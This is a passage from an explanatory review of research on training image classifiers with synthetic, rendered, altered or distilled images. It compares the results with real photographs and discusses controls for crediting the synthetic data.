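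Training on rendered images also worked better than training on photographs in *SynGallery* (Bartkowiak, Markil and colleagues, 2026), for a similar reason. The task was to identify individual paintings in the Metropolitan Museum of Art from visitors' photographs. The museum's catalogue photographs show each painting flat, evenly lit and without its surroundings. The researchers placed these photographs on the walls of randomly generated 3D galleries, with varied frames, lighting and sometimes glass, and rendered each from five angles. They scored the results out of 100 on a measure that rewards both correct identification and greater confidence in correct answers than in wrong ones. Training on 12,403 catalogue photographs gave a score of 67.18, compared with 73.47 for the same number of renderings.

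Most of the gain disappeared when the renderings showed only the frontal view. Adding blur, sensor noise and compression to make them resemble phone pictures lowered the score. Measured with another vision network, the renderings were no closer to visitors' photographs than the catalogue pictures were. The benefit therefore came from varied views of the painting rather than realism. The result is weak evidence about inventing images of a whole class, because this is a retrieval task with a pre-trained network and only 148 test photographs, and the surface of every virtual canvas is itself a photograph. But it does show that the size and even the direction of the gap depend on which photographs are used for comparison. A network trained on catalogue pictures also faces a distribution shift when tested on visitors' snapshots.

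### Generators trained on the photographs they replace

Classifiers trained on generated images come closest to those trained on photographs when the generator learned from the same photographs. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) trained Imagen further on ImageNet's pictures. A ResNet-50 trained only on the resulting images reached 69.24% on the real validation set, within 4 points of the 73.1% that Ravuri and Vinyals obtained with photographs.

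Even under these conditions, synthetic images lack some of the variety of photographs. In *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets*, Yamaguchi and Fukuda (2023) added noise to real photographs and had a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 remove it. The more noise they added, the less of the original picture remained, until the image was fully synthetic. Accuracy on real photographs fell from 89.5% when the classifier was trained on photographs to 88.8% when the training images had gone through 30 of 100 noise steps, 87.4% after 50, 85.8% after 70 and 84.2% for fully synthetic images.

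In Yamaguchi and Fukuda's experiment, a separator distinguished the fully synthetic images from photographs with only 56% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The loss of about 5 points therefore probably has little to do with visible flaws in individual images. Odunlami and colleagues, by contrast, found almost perfect separation for large text-to-image models. When Yamaguchi and Fukuda plotted the images' features, the synthetic ones were concentrated around the most typical examples and missed the edges of the real distribution. They suggest that the denoising process causes this, because each step moves an image towards a more probable one.

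In a May 2026 study, classifiers trained only on synthetic images were more accurate than those trained on photographs. Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026), in *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation*, trained a diffusion model on the photographs of ImageNet-100. They gave it, instead of a class name or caption, a list of numbers that another network had calculated from a photograph. The model then used different random noise to generate new images with similar content. The best results came from numbers calculated by DINOv2, a network that learns visual features without labels.

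A ResNet-50 trained on photographs reached 77.3% accuracy. Trained on the same number of synthetic images, it reached about 70%, and with four times as many synthetic images it reached 79.3%. When the images came from a diffusion model given only class labels, accuracy never exceeded 68.5%, which supports the view that most generated datasets lack variety within each class.

The comparison favours the synthetic images in one respect, because the network trained on photographs had only the original pictures and standard processing. When Karthikeyan and colleagues trained on photographs with Mixup, a common technique that blends pairs of training pictures and their labels, accuracy was 81.6%. The synthetic images also depended on photographs. The diffusion model and the feature network were trained on them, and each generated image started from the features of one of the photographs it was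 meant to replace. This method could help a hospital that is not allowed to share its patients' scans, but not a developer who has no photographs of the objects.

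## How much of the accuracy is owed to the synthetic images

A classifier trained on synthetic images may owe its accuracy on photographs to other photographs used in its development. The image generator may have learned from photographs of the same objects. A high score then shows that the synthetic images kept enough information from those photographs, but training the classifier on the photographs themselves might have worked better. Developers may also mix photographs into the training set, and those photographs alone might explain the score. Or they may fit the network's final layer to labelled photographs. The score then shows that the network learned useful features from the synthetic images, but not that it learned the classes from them. A network with pre-trained weights, like the one Valtchev and Wu used to classify cats and dogs, has already learned from other photographs. Many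 experiments use photographs in several of these ways.

### Photographs retrieved from the generator's training data

*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) measures what the generator itself contributes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on LAION-2B, an open collection of two billion captioned web images. To get training images for any class, a developer can therefore either generate them or search LAION-2B for photographs. Geng and colleagues call the search the retrieval baseline.

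They started from a CLIP model pretrained on LAION-2B and trained it further on five tasks: ImageNet, textures, aircraft models, car models and flower species. For the synthetic sets, they used a language model to turn class names into varied captions and Stable Diffusion to make images from the captions. For the retrieved sets, they used either pictures whose captions contained the class name or pictures that a second CLIP model matched to it, whichever worked better on validation photographs. They removed retrieved pictures that duplicated test photographs. In both sets, they kept only the 30% of images in each class with the highest CLIP match to the class name.

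The table gives the results for aircraft, the task on which synthetic images helped most. The researchers got these accuracies by fitting a new final layer to the benchmark's own labelled photographs.

| Images used for further training | Number | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.9 |
| Synthetic | 139,000 | 68.7 |
| Synthetic | 250,000 | 70.7 |
| Synthetic | 500,000 | about 72 |
| Retrieved photographs | 15,000 | about 72 |
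| Retrieved photographs | 139,000 | 82.7 |

The retrieved photographs used as a baseline matched or beat synthetic images on all five tasks and never made accuracy worse. Synthetic images raised accuracy by up to 7 points, but 15,000 photographs did as much as 500,000 synthetic images, and 139,000 photographs raised it by almost 18 points. On textures, 110,000 synthetic images raised zero-shot accuracy from 56.3% to 59.6%, but larger sets then lowered it. On ImageNet, cars and flowers, synthetic images could make zero-shot accuracy worse than with no further training.

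The result held for ImageNet and aircraft when the researchers used two earlier versions of Stable Diffusion and when they based the prompts on the retrieved pictures' captions. It also held on the benchmarks after they removed retrieved pictures that resembled the benchmarks' training photographs. Accuracy fell when they added synthetic images to the full set of retrieved aircraft photographs.

### Generator artefacts and wrong details

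Synthetic images contain small flaws, such as blurred edges, and errors in the objects they show. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but Stable Diffusion often drew a different arrangement. People could easily see that its flutes were wrong, but CLIP scored several of them higher than most of the retrieved flute pictures, so filtering with CLIP did not remove them.

To separate the two problems, Geng and colleagues put generator flaws into real photographs. They added noise to each retrieved photograph and used Stable Diffusion to remove it, much as Yamaguchi and Fukuda did with CIFAR-10. The noise strength, γ, ranged from 0 to 1.

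When the treatment strength γ is low, a picture keeps its content but picks up the generator's artefacts. On aircraft, training on even the most weakly treated photographs gave lower accuracy than training on untouched ones. On ImageNet, accuracy hardly changed until γ reached 0.5. Aircraft pictures treated at 0.5 have heavy artefacts but still show the right number of engines, and training on them gave clearly better results than training on fully synthetic images. Artefacts therefore explain part of the shortfall, and differences in content explain much of the rest.

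Wrong details cannot account for the whole difference in content, though. At γ of 0.6 and above, the treatment damaged the engines and wheels, but the treated pictures still made better training data than synthetic ones. Geng and colleagues speculate that the treated pictures keep the overall composition of real photographs. This would fit the evidence that generated images lack variety.

The experiment has limits. It used Stable Diffusion 1.x, the only modern text-to-image family with open training data at the time. Newer generators may draw engines more accurately, but the tests in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* give little reason to expect better training data from short prompts. The CLIP model had already been trained on LAION-2B, so the retrieved photographs mostly gave it further training on a selection of the same material. Retrieval also requires a collection that contains good pictures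 of the objects. Geng and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion to real medical images, and a classifier trained on its output did better than one trained on medical pictures retrieved from LAION.

### Whether a generator can add information

There is a general argument for expecting retrieved photographs to win. Let W stand for the facts about the world that a classifier needs, D for the generator's training data, and S for its output. If the generator uses only D and random numbers, then S can depend on W only through D. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, then gives

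I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D),

where the mutual information I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It also follows that I(W; D, S) = I(W; D), so adding synthetic images to the photographs they came from contributes no information about the world.

The theorem limits the information in the images, but a network with limited data and training time never extracts all of it. Flipping a photograph left to right adds no information to D either, yet it often improves a classifier, because whoever chose to flip it knew that a mirrored dog is still a dog. Similarly, Kua and Song (2026) note in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* that a generator's design and training objective carry assumptions about images. Images generated under those assumptions might improve a classifier even without new photographs.

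Generators also make it easy to select and balance training images. Tian, Fan and colleagues, in *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data*, compare a generator to hundreds of datasets at once, because a developer can ask it for cars, flowers or dogs in any proportion, whereas the search of LAION-2B for aircraft yielded only 139,000 pictures after filtering. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) describes a way to keep choosing which images to generate during training. This method led to higher accuracy on real photographs than earlier synthetic versions of ImageNet-100, with 4.6 million fewer images. But developers can also select real images by searching for them, so any advantage synthetic images have over a huge unsorted collection may come entirely from selection.

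Synthetic images that combine things in new ways are harder to match by searching for existing photographs. If no photograph shows a particular aircraft over water, a generator that has learned about both can still draw the combination. Geng and colleagues consider such images, which are rare or absent in the generator's training data, the natural next step. The museum renderings of Bartkowiak and colleagues combine catalogue photographs with virtual galleries. A model trained on at most 24,490 of these renderings did better than one trained on 397,000 photographs, provided the test excluded pictures of things outside the set of paintings. The inequality still holds here if the rendering program is counted as a source, because it adds information about perspective and lighting that flat catalogue photographs lack. A language model that writes captions also counts as a source.

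### Adding synthetic images to photographs

In 2023, Azizi and colleagues reported that adding images from their version of Imagen to ImageNet's photographs improved classification. But Imagen had been trained on a very large outside collection before they adapted it to ImageNet. Kua and Song point out that such experiments don't separate the value of the generated images from that of the knowledge gained from outside data.

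In their own study, published in November 2026, they trained each generator only on photographs that the classifier also received. They trained four kinds of network from scratch on six datasets, with up to eight synthetic images per photograph. For comparison, they added copies of the photographs altered by edits such as rotations, crops and colour changes. The table shows results for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a standard diffusion model as the generator.

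| Network | Photographs alone (%) | Plus one altered copy each (%) | Plus one synthetic image each (%) | Plus eight synthetic images each (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.7 | 76.9 | 75.9 | 77.1 |
| ViT | 58.7 | 61.3 | 63.1 | 73.1 |
| Swin-T | 58.7 | 61.4 | 63.9 | 72.2 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.9 | 46.6 | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The generator does not account for all of ConvNeXt-V2's gain of almost 24 points. Each network made the same number of passes through its training set whatever its size, so adding eight images per photograph meant nine times as many training steps. Kua and Song found that altered copies of the photographs produced most of the largest gains when the number of steps was the same. With one added image per photograph, accuracy was 1 to 3 points higher with synthetic images than with altered copies on three networks, and 1 point lower on ResNet-18. ResNet-18 trained on photographs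 alone was still more accurate than the other three networks trained with eight synthetic images per photograph.

In the best cases, adding synthetic images raised accuracy as much as adding the same number of photographs. ConvNeXt-V2 reached 61.0% when trained on a fifth of the photographs in CIFAR-10. Adding one synthetic image for each photograph, using the most helpful generator, raised this to 71.0%, as did doubling the number of photographs. For ResNet-18, adding synthetic images in the same way raised accuracy from 84.2% to 86.3%, while doubling the photographs raised it to 90.2%.

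Kua and Song also prove a bound on how far a classifier trained on the mixture can fall short of the best one of its type. With α synthetic images per photograph, one term of the bound is

2α / (1 + α) × d,

where d, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and generated distributions assign to any set of images. Other terms shrink as the training set grows. The gain from synthetic images also cannot exceed the amount by which the classifier trained on photographs alone falls short of the best one, which may be why strong networks gained little.

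Comparing any classifier's error on generated images with its error on photographs gives a minimum for d. For CIFAR-100, the estimated minimum was 0.17 for the diffusion model in the table and 0.70 for an older type of generator that produces blurry images. Adding one blurry image per photograph lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by four points. On five of the six datasets, generators with larger estimates tended to help less, though this may be partly because the estimates and the gains were calculated from some of the same test results. The bound does not predict the size of any gain. For the text-to-image generators whose images Odunlami and colleagues could distinguish from photographs almost perfectly, d would be close to 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

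### A few photographs and many synthetic images

Synthetic images can help more when photographs are scarce. In *Beyond Objects*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted text-to-image models to a handful of photographs per class. A generator adapted this way may copy incidental details of those few pictures. If every photograph of one aircraft shows water behind it, the generator may put water behind that aircraft every time, and the classifier may learn to identify the aircraft by the water.

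BeyondOBjects (BOB) first has another model describe the background and pose in each photograph, and includes these descriptions in the captions used to adapt the image generator. When generating images, it pairs each class with backgrounds and poses drawn at random from all classes. Yang reports in *Introducing BeyondOBjects, a New Method to Improve Image Classification Models* that a classifier trained on five photographs per aircraft type reached 44.4% accuracy, and that adding BOB's images raised this to 57.4%. Training on ten photographs per type without synthetic images gave 55.7%.

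The method seems to need both descriptions and random pairing. In one comparison, adapting the generator with neither gave 68.0% accuracy. Adding only descriptions lowered this to 65.9%, adding only random pairing raised it to 70.1%, and adding both raised it to 73.8%. Yang also checked whether the describing model had leaked its own knowledge of the classes, and found no correlation between how well different describing models could classify the pictures and how accurate the resulting classifiers were.

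This is good evidence for recombination, because the gain depended on how the method paired aircraft with backgrounds. It does not show that five photographs are enough on their own to reach 57.4%, because the generator and the classifier, a CLIP model, were both trained on large web collections that include aircraft. Retrieved aircraft photographs might have helped more than the synthetic images, as they did for Geng and colleagues.

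### Laboratory and medical images

Applied researchers often ask how many photographs they can replace with synthetic ones. In *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to detect air bubbles in a laboratory robot's pipette tips. Bubbles are rare in normal use, so the researchers used a Google image generator to edit real photographs of tips, changing the liquid and adding or removing bubbles. They kept the training set at 2,240 images and tested every version of the classifier on 480 photographs.

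| Synthetic images | Photographs | Accuracy (%) | Approximate errors in 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,240 | 99.58 | 2 |
| 560 | 1,680 | 99.58 | 2 |
| 1,120 | 1,120 | 99.38 | 3 |
| 1,680 | 560 | 99.17 | 4 |
| 2,240 | 0 | 85.03 | 72 |

These figures don't show that synthetic images can replace three-quarters of the photographs, because the total number of images stayed fixed and we can't tell how well 560 photographs would have done alone. The camera never moved and the background was always black, so 560 might have been enough. The synthetic images also depended on photographs in two ways, since each began as an edited photograph and the current classifier screened the results.

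Narahari, Rajendran and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading*, replaced some photographs of five-day-old human embryos with synthetic images. They trained separate classifiers to grade an embryo's expansion, its inner cell mass and its outer layer, each on 4,000 images. Replacing 20% of the photographs significantly lowered accuracy for expansion at all three of the image generator's guidance settings. For the inner cell mass, replacing 20% did not significantly lower accuracy at any setting, and replacing 40% did so at only one. With 80% replaced, all the classifiers did significantly worse.

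A loss in accuracy that is not statistically significant may still be real, especially with only five training runs per condition. The study also provides little evidence about whether synthetic images reduce the number of photographs needed, because the generator was trained on 85,716 photographs, more than 21 times as many as the classifier received. Both sets came from the same clinic's 2022 images, so the generator may have been trained on some of the pictures used to measure accuracy. A generator trained on another clinic's images could still be useful to a small clinic that cannot obtain those images.

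*Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (Noriega Cedeño, 2026) found that synthetic images did not help every classifier. The study used 12 GANs, one for each combination of diagnosis and viewing direction, each trained on only about 310 to 521 scans. The table shows average accuracy over ten training runs, with one synthetic scan added for each real one after a filter had removed unusual images.

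| Classifier | Real scans alone (%) | With synthetic scans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees voting) | 80.7 | 79.6 |
| Small convolutional network | 93.9 | 94.7 |
| MobileViTV2, pre-trained on ImageNet | 94.2 | 95.0 |

Only the improvement for MobileViTV2 remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Noriega Cedeño removed 104 training scans that also appeared in the test set, chose the final version of each network on real scans only, and gave MobileViTV2 the same limit on training steps with and without synthetic scans. These unusually careful controls make the gain of about 1 point believable, but it is small. Even the best GAN covered less than 9% of the variety in its real scans by one common measure, which may be why the synthetic scans added so little. The study did not compare them with altered copies of real scans, which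 might have helped as much.

### Linear probing

Some of the highest accuracies reported for synthetic training come from linear probing. After training on synthetic images, the frozen network turns each labelled photograph x into a list of numbers h(x), its features, and a new final layer converts these into class probabilities:

p(class | x) = softmax(W h(x) + b).

The developer fits the final classifier's weights W and biases b to real photographs with real labels. For ImageNet, there are normally more than a million of these photographs, and W contains about 770,000 adjustable numbers in a medium-sized vision transformer. High accuracy shows that the features learned from synthetic images separate the classes in a simple way, but the link between those features and the class names is learned from the labelled photographs.

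StableRep, which Tian and colleagues describe and build on, learns features from images generated from real captions. It treats images with the same caption as belonging together. For an image with features a, and other images with features b₁, b₂ and so on, the network calculates

qᵢ = exp(a·bᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(a·bⱼ / τ),

where τ controls how sharply the values favour the most similar images. Training raises q for images generated from the same caption and lowers it for the others. SynCLR, Tian and colleagues' own method, replaces the real captions with 150 million captions from a language model and makes four images from each with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Grouping images by caption worked better than training on class labels. In a smaller test on the same kind of synthetic data, it gave 75.3% on ImageNet after linear probing, against 71.9% for class labels.

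| Method | Training pictures | ImageNet (%) | Aircraft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableRep | 100 million synthetic | 75.7 | 59.2 |
| SynCLR | 600 million synthetic | 80.7 | 81.7 |
| CLIP | 400 million real | 80.2 | 59.5 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million real | 83.9 | 79.4 |

All four rows use medium-sized networks and linear probing. SynCLR's 80.7% is far above the 42.9% that Sariyildiz and colleagues obtained on ImageNet with a classifier trained only on Stable Diffusion images. The two figures answer different questions, though, because SynCLR's final layer learned from ImageNet's photographs. (SynCLR also used vastly more images and a different network.)

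SynCLR's large lead over CLIP on aircraft is probably also due to training data tailored to the benchmarks. Tian and colleagues took class names from the benchmarks, including the aircraft one, and generated extra images for some of them, while CLIP was trained on a general collection. They acknowledge that this may explain the result and present it as an advantage of synthetic data when the developer knows the task in advance. The retrieval baseline gives real photographs the same advantage.

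Linear probing can also hide what a network failed to learn from synthetic images. In the aircraft experiment of Geng and colleagues, a network trained on 500,000 synthetic images and one trained on 15,000 retrieved photographs reached about the same accuracy after linear probing. When the same networks were tested zero-shot, without fitting a new layer to the benchmark's photographs, the one trained on synthetic images scored 28.9% and the other 39.5%. The synthetic images had improved the features, but their engines and wheels were wrong too often for the network to learn to tell the aircraft apart.

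SynthCLIP (Hammoud et al., 2024) trains a CLIP model entirely on generated images and captions. The model can classify images without a fitted final layer, so its zero-shot accuracy is more direct evidence of what it learned from synthetic images than a linear probe's accuracy. However, the image generator was itself trained on photographs.

### Controls for crediting synthetic images

A study that credits synthetic images with an accuracy should rule out the other sources that could have produced it.

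| Other possible source | Control |
|---|---|
| Photographs in the generator's training data | Train on photographs retrieved from that data |
| Photographs in the mixed training set | Train on the same photographs without the synthetic images |
| Longer training or more varied copies | Add altered photographs and match the number of training steps |
| A pre-trained starting network | Test that network before the synthetic training |
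| A final layer fitted to photographs | Fit the same layer to the starting network, and report zero-shot accuracy where possible |
| Test photographs seen by the generator or used as references | Remove them, including near-copies |
| Chance, or a favourable choice of network | Repeat the training and try several kinds of network |

Developers should also use photographs to choose between versions of a classifier, because a version can score well on synthetic images and fail completely on real ones. They should count those photographs among the real images used, along with any that guided the prompts, filters or generator settings.

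Some of these controls are impossible with a closed generator, because outsiders cannot search its training data. A developer can still show that a classifier performs better with the generator's images than with only the photographs at hand. That may be all a laboratory or clinic needs to know, but it doesn't show whether the generator added anything beyond access to other people's photographs.

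## Training on altered or abstract images in which people cannot see the object

In most of the experiments described so far, a person could see the labelled object in the training images. But some networks label ordinary photographs far better than chance after training on images in which people see a different object. Photographs of the objects still contributed to all of these results, usually through another network that had already learned from them.

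### Useful features that people do not notice

An adversarial example is an image with pixel changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier mislabel it. Many researchers had attributed these errors to defects in the network, such as fitting chance patterns in the training set. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the errors can also arise because networks use faint patterns that really predict the class.

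Their definitions cover two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Writing E for the average over all images and δ for a small change to the pixels, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

and robust if it stays useful under the worst allowed change to each image:

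E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

For example, suppose a measure of ear shape equals 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and the allowed changes can shift it by at most 0.1. Its worst-case average is 0.9, so it is robust. A faint pixel pattern for which y · f(x) averages 0.5 is also useful, but if the same small changes can shift it by 2, its worst-case average is −1.5 and it points to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

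### A training set whose labels look wrong

To test whether non-robust features are enough for real accuracy, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only those features pointed to the correct class. They first trained an ordinary network C on the photographs in CIFAR-10. For each training photograph x they then picked a target class t and searched for the small change that would best persuade C that the photograph belonged to t:

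x_adv = the image x′ with the lowest loss L_C(x′, t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

They labelled the altered photograph t, trained a new network from scratch on the altered set, and tested it on unaltered test photographs with their correct labels.

The limit ε on the change to each picture was 0.5. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so this allows a typical change of about 0.009 per number (0.5/√3072), less than 1% of the brightness range. A person shown an altered picture of a dog labelled "frog" still sees a dog and concludes that the label is wrong.

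The researchers chose the targets in two ways. One was to pick them at random, which makes the visible content useless for predicting the label. The other was to move every class to the next one on the list, so that all dogs are labelled "frogs" and a network that learned from what people see would call the dogs in the test set frogs. The second column of results is for nine groups of animals from ImageNet.

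| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | ImageNet animals accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered photographs, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 classes in the nine groups are dogs, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58% if every class had the same number of test photographs.

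The network trained with fixed targets gave the correct label for 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs and the shifted label, which matches the visible content of its training images, for only 16.2%. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure after replacing C with a robust network, which they had trained on adversarial examples to discourage it from using non-robust features. The new classifier gave the correct label for 5.8% of the test photographs and the shifted label for 65.5%. The result therefore depends on the faint patterns that an ordinary network uses, rather than on altering photographs in general.

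The accuracy also carried over to CIFAR-10.1, a new test set that Recht and colleagues built for CIFAR-10, where the two classifiers scored 55% (random targets) and 44% (fixed targets). The researchers could not have used held-out images from the altered set to pick versions of their networks that happened to do well, because those images were also labelled wrongly. They reported the last version of each network rather than the best.

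Another of their training sets gave much higher accuracy. They started from a randomly chosen photograph and adjusted its pixels until an ordinary network's final features for it matched those for a different photograph, x, then gave the result x's label. The resulting images look more like the random starting photographs than like x. A network trained on them labelled 87.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly.

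### Replies to the experiment

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in the journal *Distill* in August 2019, Goh (2019) pointed out that the small pixel changes may also slightly strengthen robust patterns. When targets are random, the visible content is otherwise unrelated to the label, so a network can learn from even a slight connection. To measure this, Goh trained a simple linear classifier on the altered images using ten features known to be robust. It scored 23.5% on the test photographs after training with random targets, but only 6.81%, which is below chance, with fixed targets. Some of the original experiment's 63.3% accuracy with random targets may therefore come from robust features, and the amount could be larger than 23.5% suggests because Goh's classifier was so simple. The 43.7% with fixed targets is better evidence for non-robust features, because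 robust features would have lowered it.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit only the flaws of one classifier. They do not fool other networks, and a new network trained on them cannot learn to classify photographs. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this and write that they never meant to claim all adversarial examples come from useful features.

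Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) is the reply that matters most for synthetic training. It reports that a network can learn to classify photographs from a training set in which no image has been altered and every label is another model's mistake. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate how this could work with a moderately accurate model that associates green backgrounds with frogs. The model labels a horse in a field "frog", and a new network trained on that label also learns to associate green with frogs, so it classifies many real frogs correctly. On this account, the wrong labels pass on part of what the first model learned.

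Wallace explained the original experiment by saying that the altered images similarly pass on what network C had learned. Engstrom and colleagues agree, but add that the transfer could produce real accuracy only if C's features were useful on new photographs. They also rule out that the images simply encode C's adjustable numbers, because networks of other designs learned from the altered images too.

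The experiment shows only a limited amount about synthetic images, because C had learned from 50,000 correctly labelled photographs and the altered images passed on some of what it had learned. The method can train a classifier on images in which people cannot see the right object, but it still requires photographs of the objects.

### Photographs with 95% of their pixels masked

Networks can also label photographs correctly when almost nothing of the picture is left. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) use the term "overinterpretation" for when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. The remaining pixels in their experiments keep their original colours, so nothing has been added to the image, unlike in an adversarial example.

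They started with a whole photograph and a trained network, and repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its answer. On CIFAR-10 they kept the last 5% of pixels, about 51 out of 1,024. The table shows accuracies for ResNet-18, one of the network designs they used.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | Whole photographs | 95.2 |
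| Whole photographs | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8 |
| Whole photographs | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1 |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0 |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3 |

Four people tried to classify 100 of the masked pictures, all of which the networks had labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence. With 5% of the pixels visible, the people got an average of 19.2% right, compared with about 94% for people looking at whole CIFAR-10 pictures in an earlier test. Their accuracy rose steadily as more of each picture became visible.

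The comparison exaggerates the difference between people and machines, because the procedure chose each set of pixels to preserve one particular network's answer. It is fairer to compare people with another network that the pixels were not chosen for. Carter and colleagues gave the pixels chosen for one ResNet-18 to a second ResNet-18, trained in the same way from a different random start, and its accuracy was 25.8%. Two other network designs scored 29.2% and 27.5%. These figures are not far above the human result.

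The 95.0% accuracy of a network trained on the selected pixels is more surprising, and the researchers take it as proof that the pixels contain patterns that hold across the whole dataset. The result held up when they selected the pixels with one network design and trained another on them. However, a network trained on whole photographs chose the pixels for both the training and the test images, and the positions it chose may reveal each image's class. The choice of 51 positions out of 1,024 can encode almost 300 bits of information, while naming one of ten classes takes about 3.3. A new network could in principle learn which positions tend to be kept for each class and hardly use the colours.

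The test photographs were masked in the same way as the training photographs, so the 95.0% accuracy doesn't show how well a network trained on 51 pixels per picture would classify whole photographs. The experiment is much better evidence about networks trained normally, since it shows that they can be highly confident based on pixels that people cannot interpret.

On ImageNet, a network trained and tested on a selected 10% of pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, about 6 points lower than with whole photographs. The pixels that mattered were often outside the object, near the borders of the picture. In a photograph of a pizza, for example, they were concentrated on the rim of the plate and the table.

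Randomly removing a fifth of the pixels from every training and test image made the networks depend on larger parts of the picture. For ResNet-18, this lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1 point but raised it by about 5 points on versions of the test photographs with blur, noise and other damage. Depending on a few pixels may therefore make a network less accurate on damaged images, a weakness that ordinary test accuracy does not reveal.

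### Dataset distillation

Gradient matching, a common approach to dataset distillation, adjusts a small set of synthetic images until training on them would change a network the same way training on the photographs would.

Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, apply this to linear probing. Let φ be the frozen network, or backbone, and W the weights of the final layer. At each step the method fills W with random values and computes the loss on a batch of photographs and on the synthetic images:

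ℓ_real = CE(W φ(X_real), Y_real) and ℓ_syn = CE(W φ(X_syn), Y_syn).

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The gradient of each loss with respect to W is the list of small adjustments that would change the loss fastest. The method compares the directions of the two gradients:

mismatch = 1 − cos( ∂ℓ_real/∂W, ∂ℓ_syn/∂W ).

It then traces the mismatch back through the backbone to the synthetic images and changes their pixels to reduce it. After 5,000 steps, the researchers discard W and train a new final layer on the finished images.

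The formula also explains why the images do not have to look like anything. For a single image x, the gradient is

∂ℓ/∂W = (p − y) φ(x)ᵀ,

where p is the list of class probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The pixels affect this gradient only through the features φ(x). Any image with suitable features will do, whatever a person sees in it.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs for DINOv2 and the average for four backbones.

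| Images used to train the final layer | DINOv2 (%) | Average of four backbones (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One random photograph per class | 50.3 | 39.6 |
| The most typical photograph of each class | 69.5 | 59.7 |
| One optimised synthetic image per class | 75.0 | 67.9 |
| All 1.3 million photographs | 83.0 | 80.0 |

The 75.0% accuracy with 1,000 synthetic images, one per class, depends on features that DINOv2 had already learned from photographs. The synthetic images only trained the final layer to connect those features with 1,000 class names, so the result does not show that one image can teach a network what a class looks like. One random photograph per class already gives about 50% accuracy. The optimised images add almost 25 points to that, but their accuracy is only 5.5 points higher than with well-chosen photographs. The optimisation also used ImageNet's labelled photographs throughout,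 so the method reduces later training but not the need for photographs.

Many of the finished images show a recognisable object, partly because Cazenavette and colleagues build each image up from coarse to fine resolution, and partly because they randomly crop, flip and add noise to the images during optimisation. Without these random changes, the images are blobs of colour with only a hint of shape, and people cannot recognise the object. On ImageNet-100 with DINOv2, training on the blobs still gave higher accuracy (82.6%) than training on one random photograph per class (74.8%), though lower than training on the normal synthetic images (91.5%).

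The blobs worked much less well with other backbones. When the researchers used the blobs optimised for DINOv2 to train final layers on the other three, accuracy averaged 31.6%, compared with 80.9% for the normal synthetic images. The blobs' usefulness therefore depended mostly on peculiarities of DINOv2, while the more recognisable images contained information that several networks could use. This suggests that visible structure helps when the developer does not know which network the images will be used with.

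Distillation is harder for networks trained from scratch. In *Learnability-Guided Diffusion for Dataset Distillation*, Chan-Santiago and Shah (2026) used a diffusion model to make 50 images per ImageNet class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 60.1% accuracy, about the same as the best earlier method they list, at 60.2%. The images look like ordinary pictures. A second ResNet-18, the teacher, labelled several regions of each image with a probability for every class, so knowledge from photographs reached the new network through the labels as well.

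Chan-Santiago and Shah report results with plain class names for smaller tasks. Training on 50 synthetic images per class gave 85.0% accuracy on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes and 65.1% on ten harder ones. Training on the full sets of photographs gave 95.3% and 89.0%. A small set of synthetic images apparently contains most of the information needed to distinguish very different objects, but it loses more when the differences are subtle.

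### Fractals, noise and sequences of brackets

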